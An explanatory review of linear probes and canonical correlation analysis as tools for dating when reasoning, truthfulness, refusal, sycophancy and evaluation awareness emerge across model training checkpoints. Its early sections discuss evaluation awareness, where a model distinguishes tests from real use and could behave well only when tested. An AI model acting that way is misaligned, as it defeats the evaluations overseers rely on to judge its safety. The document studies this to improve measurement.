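# Linear probes and canonical correlation analysis for tracking how reasoning and alignment behaviours emerge in neural networks

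## Activations, checkpoints and the question of when a behaviour appears

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a neural network's internal activations to test whether they contain information about some property of the input, such as whether a statement is true. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is a statistical method for measuring how much two sets of activations have in common. Some language model developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at many points during training. Researchers apply both methods to successive checkpoints to try to find when reasoning skills and safety-relevant behaviours, such as refusing a dangerous request, appear.

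Developers design the training process that produces a network's mechanisms, but they do not write these behaviours into the network themselves. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that in almost all cases developers do not understand those mechanisms. Knowing when a behaviour appeared at least narrows down which part of training produced it.

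### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, or vector, for every token position. This vector is called the activation, representation or hidden state at that layer and token. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) most closely examines Olmo 3 32B, which has 64 layers and vectors of 5,120 numbers. A prompt of 100 tokens therefore produces 6,400 vectors in this model, or about 33 million numbers.

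A mechanism called attention lets the vector at one position draw on the vectors at earlier positions but never on later ones, so it matters which position a researcher examines. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) gives the example of a passage followed by a question. Anything the model has computed about the passage has to reach the answer through later positions, such as those of the question.

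The model's answer comes from the last position. A final matrix, called the unembedding or readout, has one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The model's score for token *v* is the dot product of the last activation *h* with that token's row, *h · w_v*, and tokens with high scores are likely to come next. Training changes the readout as well as the activations, so a change in the model's answers can come from either or both.

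### Training stages and checkpoints

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a large body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes three steps for the Olmo 3 models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2): up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" on material rich in mathematics, code and question answering, then 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on the model's size, to extend the length of text it can handle. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably behave as an assistant.

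Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant, usually in stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model generates its own answers and a program checks them, for example by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution. Training then reinforces the behaviour that was rewarded. These stages are small compared with pretraining. For the earlier OLMo 2, *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) lists 939,000 examples for SFT, 378,000 for DPO and 29,900 for RLVR.

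According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Laubrock credits to a 2023 paper by Zhou and colleagues, a model acquires its knowledge in pretraining, and post-training mainly sets the format and style of its answers. If this is right, activations should change little after pretraining, which probes and CCA can both test. However, pretraining and post-training are not cleanly separated. Ettinger and colleagues put instruction data and written-out reasoning into Olmo 3's midtraining mix to prepare the model for post-training, so a skill already present in the Olmo 3 base model may come partly from the kind of data used in post-training.

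A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights at one point during training. Researchers date checkpoints by the number of training steps (updates to the weights) or tokens seen so far. The onset of a behaviour is the first checkpoint at which some measure passes a stated threshold and stays above it, so the spacing of the checkpoints limits how precisely researchers can date the onset.

### The behaviours under study

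Multi-step reasoning is reaching an answer that depends on several intermediate results, which models such as Olmo 3 Think write out before answering. Truthfulness is answering in line with the facts, even when many people believe something false. Refusal is declining a request, typically a harmful one. Sycophancy is giving a less accurate answer to match what the user seems to believe or wants to hear.

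Evaluation awareness is a model's internal distinction between being tested and being in real use. This can make tests unreliable, because a model that distinguishes the two could behave well only when tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, mention a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model's outputs so often included statements that it was being evaluated.

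### Four events that "emergence" can name

Researchers who write that a behaviour emerged at some checkpoint may mean any of four events. The relevant property may have become readable, meaning that a linear classifier can recover it from the activations. The model may have begun to use that property, so that altering the activations changes the output in the corresponding way. The behaviour may have started to appear in the model's outputs, or a benchmark score may have jumped. In some well-measured cases, these events occur far apart in training.

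Subject-verb agreement is a simple example. After the words "The keys to the cabinet", the correct next word is "are", because the subject is plural. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested such sentences on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, a model with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable weights). By step 512, less than half a percent of the way through training, a probe on the final activation distinguished singular from plural subjects almost without error, but the model still chose between the two verb forms at chance level. Probes on the bare prompt tokens and on random numbers stayed near chance, so the probe's success was not an artefact of the wording or the classifier.

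A model's activations can contain information that its output does not express. The choice between "is" and "are" depends only on the difference between the readout's rows for those two words. If the activations separate singular from plural along a direction that this difference does not yet point in, that information has no effect on the choice. He and colleagues also decoded the same activations with readouts from other intermediate checkpoints, and even the best of these did no better than chance at step 512. The slow readout was therefore only part of the explanation in this case, because the activations also had to change further. In a set of much smaller models (31 million parameters, one run per setting), raising only the readout's learning rate closed a similar gap earlier, while the final losses differed by at most 0.06 nats. Two training recipes can thus produce a behaviour at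 different times and still reach nearly the same final loss.

The gap can also outlast pretraining. Laubrock gave models true and false statements, some containing a negation. Probes recovered whether the statements were true at or near ceiling in every model, including base models, but several base models did not use this information in their answers until post-training fixed the problem. A researcher who looked only at those models' answers would attribute to post-training a distinction that probes could already detect after pretraining.

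A model's outputs also depend on how it is prompted. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024) studies image generators trained to combine concepts in ways absent from their training data. At one stage, adding or subtracting a concept's component in the model's conditioning vector consistently produced the new combinations, but ordinary prompts did not yet produce them. When a model seems to gain an ability, it may therefore only be gaining the ability to respond to one sort of prompt.

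Another complication is that a benchmark score can jump while the underlying skill improves steadily. Suppose that a problem has ten steps, that a model gets each step right with probability *p* independently of the others, and that the benchmark gives credit only for a fully correct solution. The expected score is then *p*¹⁰, which is 0.6% at *p* = 0.6, 11% at 0.8, 35% at 0.9 and 60% at 0.95. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described abilities that appear abruptly as models get larger, and in 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the choice of metric can create the abruptness. This is also a practical problem for developers. Ettinger and colleagues found that small models can score at chance on some tasks, and developed substitute measures to detect any progress.

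Some jumps in performance are real rather than artefacts of scoring. Course notes from the Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University, give the example of "grokking", in which a small network memorizes its training examples, does no better than chance on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly generalizes. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues showed that the mechanism behind the generalization had been growing gradually while the test score stayed flat.

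Use is the hardest of the four events to establish, because it requires an intervention. Researchers delete a component and see whether the behaviour suffers (ablation), or add a direction to the activations and see whether the output shifts (steering). *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tried to determine when readability, output and use each appear in six Pythia models with between 160 million and 12 billion parameters. It scored probes and model answers by AUROC, the probability that a random positive example ranks above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes scored at least 0.99 at every model size by step 1,000, the earliest checkpoint in the study. The 12-billion-parameter model's own answers started at 0.524 and passed 0.9 only at the last checkpoint. Steering along the probe's direction had no detectable effect in 43 of 48 combinations of model and checkpoint.

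Xun's experiment indicates that the direction a probe finds is often not the one the model uses to compute its answers. The model must still be using something in its activations, since its answers score 0.909. The experiment comes from a single-author preprint on narrow answer-format tasks, so the exact figures deserve less weight than the ordering. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) reports the same separation between the layers of a finished model. In its study of one model and 28 synthetic base conversations, a conversation partner's expertise was most readable at layer 8, where interventions had no effect on the output, and began to influence it only near layer 36.

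A claim that training made a property readable by a probe needs the untrained network as its baseline, because the architecture alone carries some information forward. Rubin and colleagues added a vector to the activations of one sentence out of nine and asked the model which sentence they had altered. After 8.4 billion training tokens, a probe on Olmo 3 32B identified the sentence in 98.3% of trials, while the model's answers were at the chance level of 11.1%. In the released base model, the answers were right 89.6% of the time, so the probe succeeded before the model's answers did, as is usual. But the same probe was already right in 37.2% of trials at step 0, when the weights were random, compared with 11.3% when the labels were shuffled.

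Evaluation awareness shows why this matters for safety. In the Olmo 3 models, Heidari and colleagues found that a linear direction already separated test prompts from real users' prompts in the base model. The separation improved after SFT and then stayed about level, while the effect of steering along the direction kept growing with each later stage. But in each of the six models they compared, which came from four families, at least 93.9% of the generated texts contained no sign of awareness. Someone watching only the outputs would have concluded that there was little evaluation awareness to track.

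### Two measuring questions

A probe tests whether a property can be read from the activations at one layer of one checkpoint. It needs labels, such as a set of statements marked true or false, and returns a score for that property. CCA measures how much two representations share. It needs no labels, only the activations of two networks, layers or checkpoints on the same inputs, and it finds weighted sums of the activations on each side that rise and fall together.

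The weighted sums are needed because the two vectors cannot be compared entry by entry. Models of different width have different numbers of entries, and the 700th entry in one model need not represent the same thing as the 700th in another. The coordinates can also drift within a single run. A similarity measure has to be insensitive to such changes, but how insensitive is a matter of choice.

Linear probes and CCA each provide information that the other doesn't. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, probed 37 early checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B for the difference between morally loaded and neutral sentences. Mean accuracy reached about 95% by step 4,000 and barely moved over the remaining 32,000 steps, although the noise level at which the probe failed kept changing in some layers. Probe accuracy can therefore stay flat while the network changes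 a good deal internally. CCA can detect that kind of change, but a fall in similarity doesn't show what the change means. It may reflect a new ability, a new output format or nothing of consequence.

### Why the evidence comes from open models

Both methods require a network's activations, and finding when a behaviour appears requires activations from checkpoints saved during training. Companies that sell access to closed models return only text, which isn't enough for either method. Open-weight releases include the final network, which researchers can probe, but often lack the earlier checkpoints needed to find when a behaviour appeared. Qwen 3 32B, for example, came out without its base model. Only fully open model families publish intermediate checkpoints along with the training data.

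Two model families dominate this research. Pythia, which the research group EleutherAI released in 2023, has checkpoints throughout pretraining for a range of model sizes, so it suits comparisons across size, but it lacks modern post-training stages. Ai2's OLMo series includes them, with checkpoints from pretraining through SFT, DPO and RLVR. The choice of models is slowly widening. In March 2026 Ai2 added a model with a mixed architecture, and its model page, *OLMo Hybrid 7B*, offers many intermediate checkpoints. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) announces checkpoints from every major training stage of another family.

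Relying on so few training runs limits what can be concluded. *Do Knowledge and Reasoning Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (2026) applied one measure of internal representations to seven checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B and eleven of Apertus 1.0 8B, another fully open model. The averages fell over training in Olmo and rose in Apertus. One run of each model is not enough to tell whether the data, the architecture or chance caused the difference, but it does show that an Olmo timeline cannot stand for language models in general. Checkpoint files can also be faulty. Xun found a widely copied set of Pythia-2.8B checkpoints in which files with different labels held identical weights, an error that would make a model appear to stop developing.

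Outsiders can establish much less about closed frontier models. In a pilot test, Laubrock asked four commercial models whether short German chat messages came from a person or an AI. Each model labelled at most 16% of the AI-written messages as AI, whichever prompt he used, although the larger models' confidence ratings often ranked the messages better than chance. He could compare such answers with the underlying activations in open models, but not in these. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all reported evaluation awareness in their own models, but Heidari and colleagues note that the reports use different metrics, which makes them hard to compare with one another or with the Olmo results. The developers hold the checkpoints that would show whether their models acquire these behaviours in the same order as Pythia and Olmo. Without access to those checkpoints, outsiders can only extrapolate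 from Pythia and Olmo, whose largest models have 12 and 32 billion parameters respectively.

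## Linear probes: how they work and what their scores mean

Most of the early dates in the previous section came from linear probes. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the method for image classifiers. Two groups working on language independently proposed the same idea that year, according to *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019).

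Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers that take the temperature at many places in a network at once. Probes don't change the network they measure. But a probe has thousands of adjustable weights of its own, so a high score can come from the network, the probe or a quirk of the test data. Much of the later work on probes has been about telling these three causes apart.

### Fitting and scoring a probe

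To find out whether a model's activations distinguish true statements from false ones, a researcher collects labelled statements, say 1,000 with half true, and sets some aside for testing. The researcher then chooses which layer and token to take the activations from. Researchers often use the last token, which can draw on all the earlier ones, or average the activations over all tokens.

The choice of token can change what a probe detects. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) used probes to look for signs that a model had seen benchmark questions during training, and took activations only from the question, before the answer. Activations computed after the answer can reflect the probability the model assigns to that answer, so a probe might detect the model's ability to answer the question rather than whether it has seen the question before.

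The researcher runs every statement through the model once and saves the activations. The model stays frozen, meaning that fitting the probe never changes the model's weights. The probe itself is usually a logistic regression. For an activation vector *h*, it gives the probability that the statement is true as

*p* = σ(*w · h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*)).

Here *w* has one weight for each number in *h*, and *b* is a constant. Fitting means choosing *w* and *b* to minimize the average of −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)] over the training statements, where *y* is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Researchers usually add a penalty on large weights. This loss has no suboptimal local minima, which Alain and Bengio gave as a reason to prefer linear probes to deeper ones.

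A simpler alternative is to subtract the mean activation of the false statements from that of the true ones and use the difference as the direction. This can give a quite different direction from logistic regression. Suppose that one activation equals the property plus some noise, *h*₁ = *y* + *n*, and another contains only the same noise, *h*₂ = *n*. The class means differ only in *h*₁, so the difference of means points along *h*₁. Logistic regression puts opposite weights on the two, because *h*₁ − *h*₂ recovers *y* exactly, so *h*₂ gets a large weight even though it contains nothing about the property on its own. A probe's weights show how to compute the property from the activations, but they can be a poor guide to which activations represent it.

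Finally, the researcher scores the probe on the held-out statements. Accuracy is the share of statements on the correct side of a cut-off, normally *p* = 0.5. AUROC has no cut-off and depends only on how the probe ranks the statements. If all the scores in a new dataset are much too high by the same amount, the probe labels everything true and its accuracy on balanced data falls to 50%, but its AUROC does not change. Many studies also fit a probe at every layer and report the best score. In a model with 40 layers, the best of the 40 noisy scores tends to be too high, so it is safer to choose the layer on one set of data and report the score on another.

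### Why a perfect fit can mean nothing

Suppose each activation vector has 4,096 numbers and the training set has 1,000 statements. A linear probe fits the training set perfectly if its weights make *w · h* equal +1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one. These conditions form a system of 1,000 linear equations in 4,096 unknowns. If no activation vector is a weighted sum of the others, the system has a solution for any labels, even randomly assigned ones. One solution is *w* = *H*ᵀ(*HH*ᵀ)⁻¹*y*, where *H* is the matrix whose rows are the activation vectors and *y* is now the list of +1s and −1s.

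In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) fitted probes for 148 kinds of object in ResNet50, an image classifier, using 50 images with the object and 50 without. Every probe classified all of its training images correctly, but the average accuracy on new images was 81%. They used no penalty on large weights. Without one, scaling up the weights of a probe that fits its training data perfectly always lowers the loss, so there is no best probe, and different fitting algorithms end up with different directions.

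Alain and Bengio had the same worry about Inception v3, another image classifier, where one layer produced 426,320 numbers per image, so they fitted each probe on a random 1,000 of these numbers.

Testing on held-out data reveals this kind of overfitting, because a probe fitted to labels set by coin flips will be right only half the time on new statements. But a probe can still score well on held-out data by detecting a regularity that the training and test sets share, such as true statements being shorter than false ones.

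### Baselines

The easiest baseline to beat is guessing the most common label every time. If 90% of the prompts in a test set are harmless, a harmfulness probe that labels everything harmless is 90% accurate, although its AUROC is only 0.5. Refitting the probe on shuffled labels takes little compute and should bring the score down to chance. If it doesn't, the test data has probably leaked into training. Repeating the test with different shuffles shows how much the score varies by luck.

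A randomly initialized network is a more demanding baseline, as Rubin and colleagues showed with an untrained Olmo 3. In Alain and Bengio's experiment with handwritten digits, the probes' test error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers of an untrained network.

To check whether the wording of the inputs alone predicts the label, researchers fit a classifier on the text without using the model. In a case Braun describes, Liu and colleagues trained a probe to detect whether Pythia-2.8B had seen a passage during training, and reported an AUROC of 0.698. But the seen and unseen passages came from different periods, and Das and colleagues showed that classifiers with no access to the model can separate such sets by topic and style. When the seen and unseen items came from the same dataset, the probe's AUROC was only 0.540 and 0.519. Those tests used a different model that had seen the items only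 once or twice, so differences in wording may not explain the whole drop.

If a text-only classifier does well, the probe's score is no longer evidence that the model has computed anything beyond the words in the text. The probe may still rely on something other than the words the classifier uses.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can memorize which labels go with which words even when the text has no suspicious wording. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a part-of-speech probe, which could learn that the vector for "walk" goes with the label "verb" without using the word's role in the sentence.

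Hewitt and Liang devised control tasks to measure how well a probe can do by memorizing a tag for each word. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags in their dataset, and the word kept that tag wherever it occurred. They then trained the same kind of probe to predict the random tags. Since these tags have nothing to do with grammar, the probe can only succeed by identifying each word and memorizing its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

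They tested this on ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe on its first layer got 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random tags right, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% of the real tags right but also 92.8% of the random ones, for a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. Dropout, the usual method of keeping probes simple, did not reliably raise selectivity. These results are a good reason to use linear probes by default.

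Selectivity can also reverse a ranking by accuracy. Hewitt and Liang fitted the same linear probe to both ELMo layers and to an untrained network that took ELMo's word vectors as input:

| Representation | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

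The first layer's probe is the most accurate, and the second layer's is hardly more accurate than a probe on an untrained network. But the second layer's probe scored 65.2% on the random tags, which indicates that it had much more trouble identifying words than the first layer's probe did, and its accuracy on the real tags was still only 0.6 points lower. Memorized words can therefore explain less of its accuracy, which makes it the more informative of the two probes despite its lower score.

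The second layer's selectivity is 5.4 points higher because its accuracy is 6.0 points lower on the random tags but only 0.6 points lower on the real ones. The whole lead thus arises because words are harder to identify from the second layer, so it doesn't show that this layer represents grammar better. Hewitt and Liang leave open which layer represents parts of speech better.

Others have criticized the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) argues that giving each word a single tag removes the ambiguity of real language and may make the task trivial. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when a random model replaced the trained one, which should not happen if the control measures only the probe's capacity to memorize. Hewitt and Liang found the opposite effect,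 with an untrained network making the control task easier. In both studies, control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe.

Control tasks need care when applied to safety-relevant properties. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a control task as assigning random labels to inputs. If each input is a different statement, one statement's random label doesn't help predict another's. Any probe will then score about 50% on held-out statements in the control task, so selectivity adds no information beyond accuracy. Hewitt and Liang's version works because it labels words, which recur. For statements about cities, an equivalent would be to give each city a random label and use that label for every statement that mentions the city.

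### Description length

Selectivity varies considerably with the probe's size and settings. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposed a measure that depends on them much less. In its setup, Alice has both the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct label a probability *p*, an efficient code needs −log₂ *p* bits for that label. This is about 0.01 bits at *p* = 0.99, 1 bit at 0.5 and 6.6 bits at 0.01. But Bob does not start with the probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to get it to him.

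In what Voita and Titov call the online code, Alice sends the labels in blocks. The first block is 0.1% of the data and costs log₂ *K* bits per label, where *K* is the number of classes. Alice and Bob then each fit the same probe on that block, and Alice uses it to encode the next one. They refit on everything sent so far and carry on, roughly doubling the data each time. The total is

*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ(block *i* + 1),

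where *t*₁ is the number of labels in the first block and *p*ᵢ is the probe fitted on blocks 1 to *i*. If a property is easy to read, the probe predicts well after a few examples and the code is short. If the probe has to memorize the labels word by word, the code is long even when the final accuracy is high. An alternative, the variational code, adds an explicit charge for the information in the probe's weights.

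Voita and Titov repeated the ELMo experiment with a larger probe. On the word vectors that enter the first layer, it correctly predicted 93.7% of the real tags and 96.3% of the random tags, so accuracy was higher on the meaningless task. The online code took 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones. At the first layer, it took 96 and 515 kilobits, compared with roughly 5,100 for sending the tags without any probe. Across ten probe settings on the word vectors, the random tags scored better than the real ones eight times by accuracy and never by description length.

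Description length also separated trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy did. In a second part-of-speech experiment, the probe's accuracy was 97.8% on ELMo's first layer and 95.7% on a version with random weights, while the online codes took 192 and 294 kilobits. The variational and online codes mostly agreed, except on coreference, the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. For the second layer, random weights made the variational code slightly shorter but the online code longer.

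Description length could be useful for studying checkpoints. Accuracy can level off early in training, as it did for Reblitz-Richardson's moral probes, but description length can keep falling after that if the property becomes easier to decode. However, neither description length nor selectivity can distinguish the property of interest from one that merely accompanies it, such as the length or layout of a prompt, which can also be very easy to decode.

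### Probes that detect something else

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested how much of a probe's accuracy comes from such accompanying features. They trained a probe to detect horses, collected images without horses that it wrongly labelled as horses, and trained a second probe to pick out those images, using no images of horses. Across all 148 objects, these second probes detected the real object with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for ordinary probes, and the directions of the two kinds of probe had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. An accuracy of 74% is high for probes trained without images of the object, though some of the overlap is harmless, since an animal wrongly labelled as a horse may well look like one.

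In language models, the accompanying feature is often the task's format. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) examined the claim that models have separate internal representations for different kinds of reasoning. They gave Qwen3-14B, with its thinking mode off, 250 questions from each of three benchmarks: LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, ARC-Challenge for induction and αNLI for abduction (inference to the best explanation). They then fitted a logistic regression probe to the activation at the last prompt token. At layer 32 of 40, the probe identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy.

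Each type of reasoning came from a single benchmark. In this dataset, "deductive" and "from LogiQA" label the same examples, so no probe could separate the two. The benchmarks differ in vocabulary and subject matter, and αNLI has two answer options while the others have four. The number of options can't fully explain the probe's accuracy, because a probe limited to the two four-option benchmarks was still nearly perfect.

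Sahoo and colleagues then used regression to remove the benchmark's identity, the number of options and the response length from the activations. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%, and they concluded that format explained the entire separation. The experiment doesn't justify that conclusion, because regressing out the benchmark's identity essentially subtracts each benchmark's mean activation. All three groups then have the same mean, and a logistic regression has almost no way to separate them. Accuracy would have fallen to chance even if Qwen3-14B represented reasoning type perfectly. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure may remove real signal, and suggest removing only the number of options and the response length in future work.

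In another check, they report that a classifier using only the number of options reached 33.3%. They describe this as partial separation, but it is exactly chance for three benchmarks. Such a classifier should reach about 67%, by identifying every αNLI question and guessing between the other two benchmarks.

The experiment therefore shows that 100% probe accuracy is no evidence of distinct modes of reasoning when each mode comes from its own dataset, though Qwen3-14B may still have such modes. Sahoo and colleagues note that using a separate dataset for each mode is standard practice.

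The wording of prompts can matter just as much. Researchers often measure evaluation awareness by taking the mean activation on prompts that announce a test, subtracting the mean on prompts that describe ordinary use, and checking how well the resulting direction separates other test prompts from real requests. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) paired each of six descriptions of a test with each of six descriptions of ordinary use, and put the resulting 36 pairs of "wrappers" around identical task text. He scored each direction by how far its AUROC on 400 labelled prompts was from 0.5 at the best layer.

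In four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, the correlation between this score and model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, depending on the wrapper. It was positive for 21 wrappers and negative for 15. For the same description of a test, the score rose with model size from 0.170 to 0.217 when the contrast was an agent in the middle of a job, but fell from 0.242 to 0.188 when the contrast was a private chat. Two earlier studies disagreed about whether the score rises or falls with size, and both of their correlations lie within Noël's range.

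A correlation over four models is fragile, but the result isn't just noise. When Noël split the scoring prompts in half, the wrappers' slopes on the two halves had a correlation of 0.776. Correlations of both signs also appeared in the Qwen3 and OLMo-2 families. Directions from different wrappers also differed, with an average cosine similarity of 0.37 (an angle of about 68 degrees), while two directions from the same wrapper but different tasks had a similarity of 0.9995.

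Noël's results concern models of different sizes, but the same problem could easily affect successive checkpoints. If training changes how a model responds to one wrapper's wording, a probe built with that wrapper will show a rise or fall that a probe built with another would not. Noël estimates that a reliable comparison between models needs about nine wrappers, if the models differ as much as published scores suggest. Adding test prompts with the same wrapper would hardly help.

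### What a failed probe shows

A chance score means that the probe could not read the property linearly from that layer and token. The property may still be present in some other form. Suppose the activations encode two features of an input, each 0 or 1, and the label is whether they match. The four combinations form the corners of a square, with matching pairs on one diagonal and mismatched pairs on the other. No straight line separates the diagonals, and a logistic regression does no better than chance, although the activations completely determine the label.

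Alain and Bengio explain why a probe's failure usually doesn't mean that the information is absent. If each layer *Z* depends on the input *X* only through the layer before it, *Y*, then the mutual information satisfies *I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*), so later layers cannot contain more information about the input than earlier ones. Yet in ResNet-50 the probes' error in identifying an image's category fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block, because the network rearranged the information it already had about the image until a linear classifier could use it. Similarly, if a probe fails at an early checkpoint and succeeds at a later one, training may have made existing information linearly readable.

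A probe may also fail because the property is readable at a different layer or only at a later token, or because the probe had too few training examples or too strong a penalty on its weights. A null result is more convincing if the same set-up, with the same number of examples, detects another property known to be present at that layer and token.

A more flexible probe misses less information, but it can also memorize more. In Hewitt and Liang's second task, predicting which word each word in a sentence depends on, a probe with a hidden layer reached 92.3% accuracy, against 89.0% for a simpler one, but it scored 93.0% on the control task. The extra accuracy might come from grammatical information that the simpler probe couldn't extract, or from memorization.

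### Better test data

The most direct way to deal with confounds is to design the dataset to exclude them. In a minimal pair, two inputs differ only in what determines the label. Take four statements: "Paris is the capital of France", "Paris is the capital of Italy", "Rome is the capital of Italy" and "Rome is the capital of France". Every word appears as often in a true statement as in a false one, so a classifier that counts words can do no better than chance. The label depends on whether the city and the country match, the same arrangement as the four corners of the square. If a linear probe succeeds on countries it wasn't trained on, the model must have combined the two names in a way that counting words does not.

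Minimal pairs control only for the confounds the researcher thought of. "Paris" and "France" occur together more often than "Paris" and "Italy", so the probe might be detecting familiar combinations rather than truth. The researcher could add false statements that sound familiar, such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia". Noël's wrappers show that identical task text isn't enough if all the pairs share one template, so the template should vary too. Researchers have since built large sets of minimal pairs for safety-relevant behaviours.

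Where pairs are impractical, a useful standard is Braun's requirement that someone who sees only the text should be unable to guess which group an item belongs to. The surest way to meet it is to assign items to groups at random before training, but only those who control the training can do this. A cheaper option is to commission new items that match the old ones. GSM1k, for example, was commissioned to match the mathematics benchmark GSM8K.

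Correcting for a confound afterwards works less well. Braun estimated how much of a probe's accuracy came from surface differences and subtracted that amount. In tests on real models, the estimate's variation between random splits was larger than the chance variation he was testing against. When he accounted for this, the *p*-value of his one significant result rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

Researchers can also fit a probe on one dataset and test it on another with a different format. Braun cites work by Marks and Tegmark in which directions for truth transferred between several datasets, a result that is hard to explain by any one dataset's format. If a probe fails to transfer, it may have relied on the first dataset's format, or the model may represent the property differently in the two settings.

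Successful transfer is weak evidence if the new dataset is also confounded. Noël's study tested all its evaluation-awareness directions on prompts that had not been used to build them. But the "test" prompts were synthetic multiple-choice questions and the "real" ones were requests from users, and a classifier that only counted words separated them with an AUROC of 0.993. Noël also took the prompt pairs that one earlier study had used to build its directions and randomly flipped the sign of each pair's difference before averaging. This should produce a meaningless direction. Across eight combinations of model and prompt layout, the average score of such directions ranged from 70% to 116% of the published value.

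## Canonical correlation analysis: the calculation, its variants and its failures

Unlike a probe, canonical correlation analysis (CCA) needs no labels. Harold Hotelling introduced it in 1936. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) brought it to deep networks, where its uses included comparing layers at different points in training. CCA scores are harder to interpret than probe scores because they depend heavily on the number of inputs, and because the variants of the method differ in how much weight they give to directions in which the activations vary little.

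### From two sets of activations to a list of correlations

Suppose a researcher runs the same *n* inputs through two checkpoints and saves the activations at one layer. The matrix *X* holds the activations from the earlier checkpoint, with one row per input and one column per dimension of the activation vector. *Y* holds those from the later checkpoint, with the inputs in the same order. The two matrices can have different numbers of columns, so canonical correlation analysis can also compare models of different widths.

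The researcher first centres the data by subtracting each column's mean, so that a constant added to every activation has no effect. The next step is to choose weights *w* for *X* and *v* for *Y* so that the weighted sums *Xw* and *Yv* have the highest possible correlation across the inputs. With the covariance matrices *A* = *X*ᵀ*X*/(*n* − 1), *B* = *Y*ᵀ*Y*/(*n* − 1) and *C* = *X*ᵀ*Y*/(*n* − 1), this correlation is

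ρ = *w*ᵀ*Cv* / √(*w*ᵀ*Aw* · *v*ᵀ*Bv*).

This problem has an exact solution. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, derive it by substituting *w* = *A*^(−1/2)*f* and *v* = *B*^(−1/2)*g*. The substitution "whitens" the activations, which means that it mixes and rescales them until each has variance 1 and no two are correlated. The formula becomes

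ρ = *f*ᵀ*Mg* / (|*f*| |*g*|), where *M* = *A*^(−1/2)*CB*^(−1/2).

Singular value decomposition factors *M* as *FRG*ᵀ. Within each of *F* and *G*, the columns are perpendicular and have length 1, and *R* is diagonal, with entries in descending order. The first columns of *F* and *G* are the *f* and *g* that give the highest correlation, ρ₁, which is the first entry of *R*. Each later pair of columns gives the highest correlation possible between weighted sums that are uncorrelated with all the earlier ones. The result is a list of canonical correlations between 0 and 1, with as many entries as the narrower matrix has columns.

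Suppose a model has only two activations, *s* and *t*, which are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Further training rotates the coordinates, so the activations at the later checkpoint are *s* + *t* and *s* − *t*. Comparing each activation with its later counterpart gives correlations of only 0.71 and −0.71. But adding the two later activations recovers *s* and subtracting them recovers *t*, so both canonical correlations are 1. If training had also replaced *t* with an unrelated signal *u*, the canonical correlations would be 1 and 0.

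Most studies reduce the list of correlations to one number, either the mean correlation or the mean squared correlation. This loses information, because a mean correlation of 0.5 could come from one direction that was preserved and one that disappeared, or from two directions that each partly changed.

### Invariance to invertible linear maps

Multiplying *X* by any invertible matrix *T* leaves every canonical correlation unchanged, because any weighted sum of the old activations is also a weighted sum of the new ones. Raghu and colleagues wanted this property because, if the next layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix *W*, a network with activations *XT* and weights *T*⁻¹*W* computes the same output as one with *X* and *W*.

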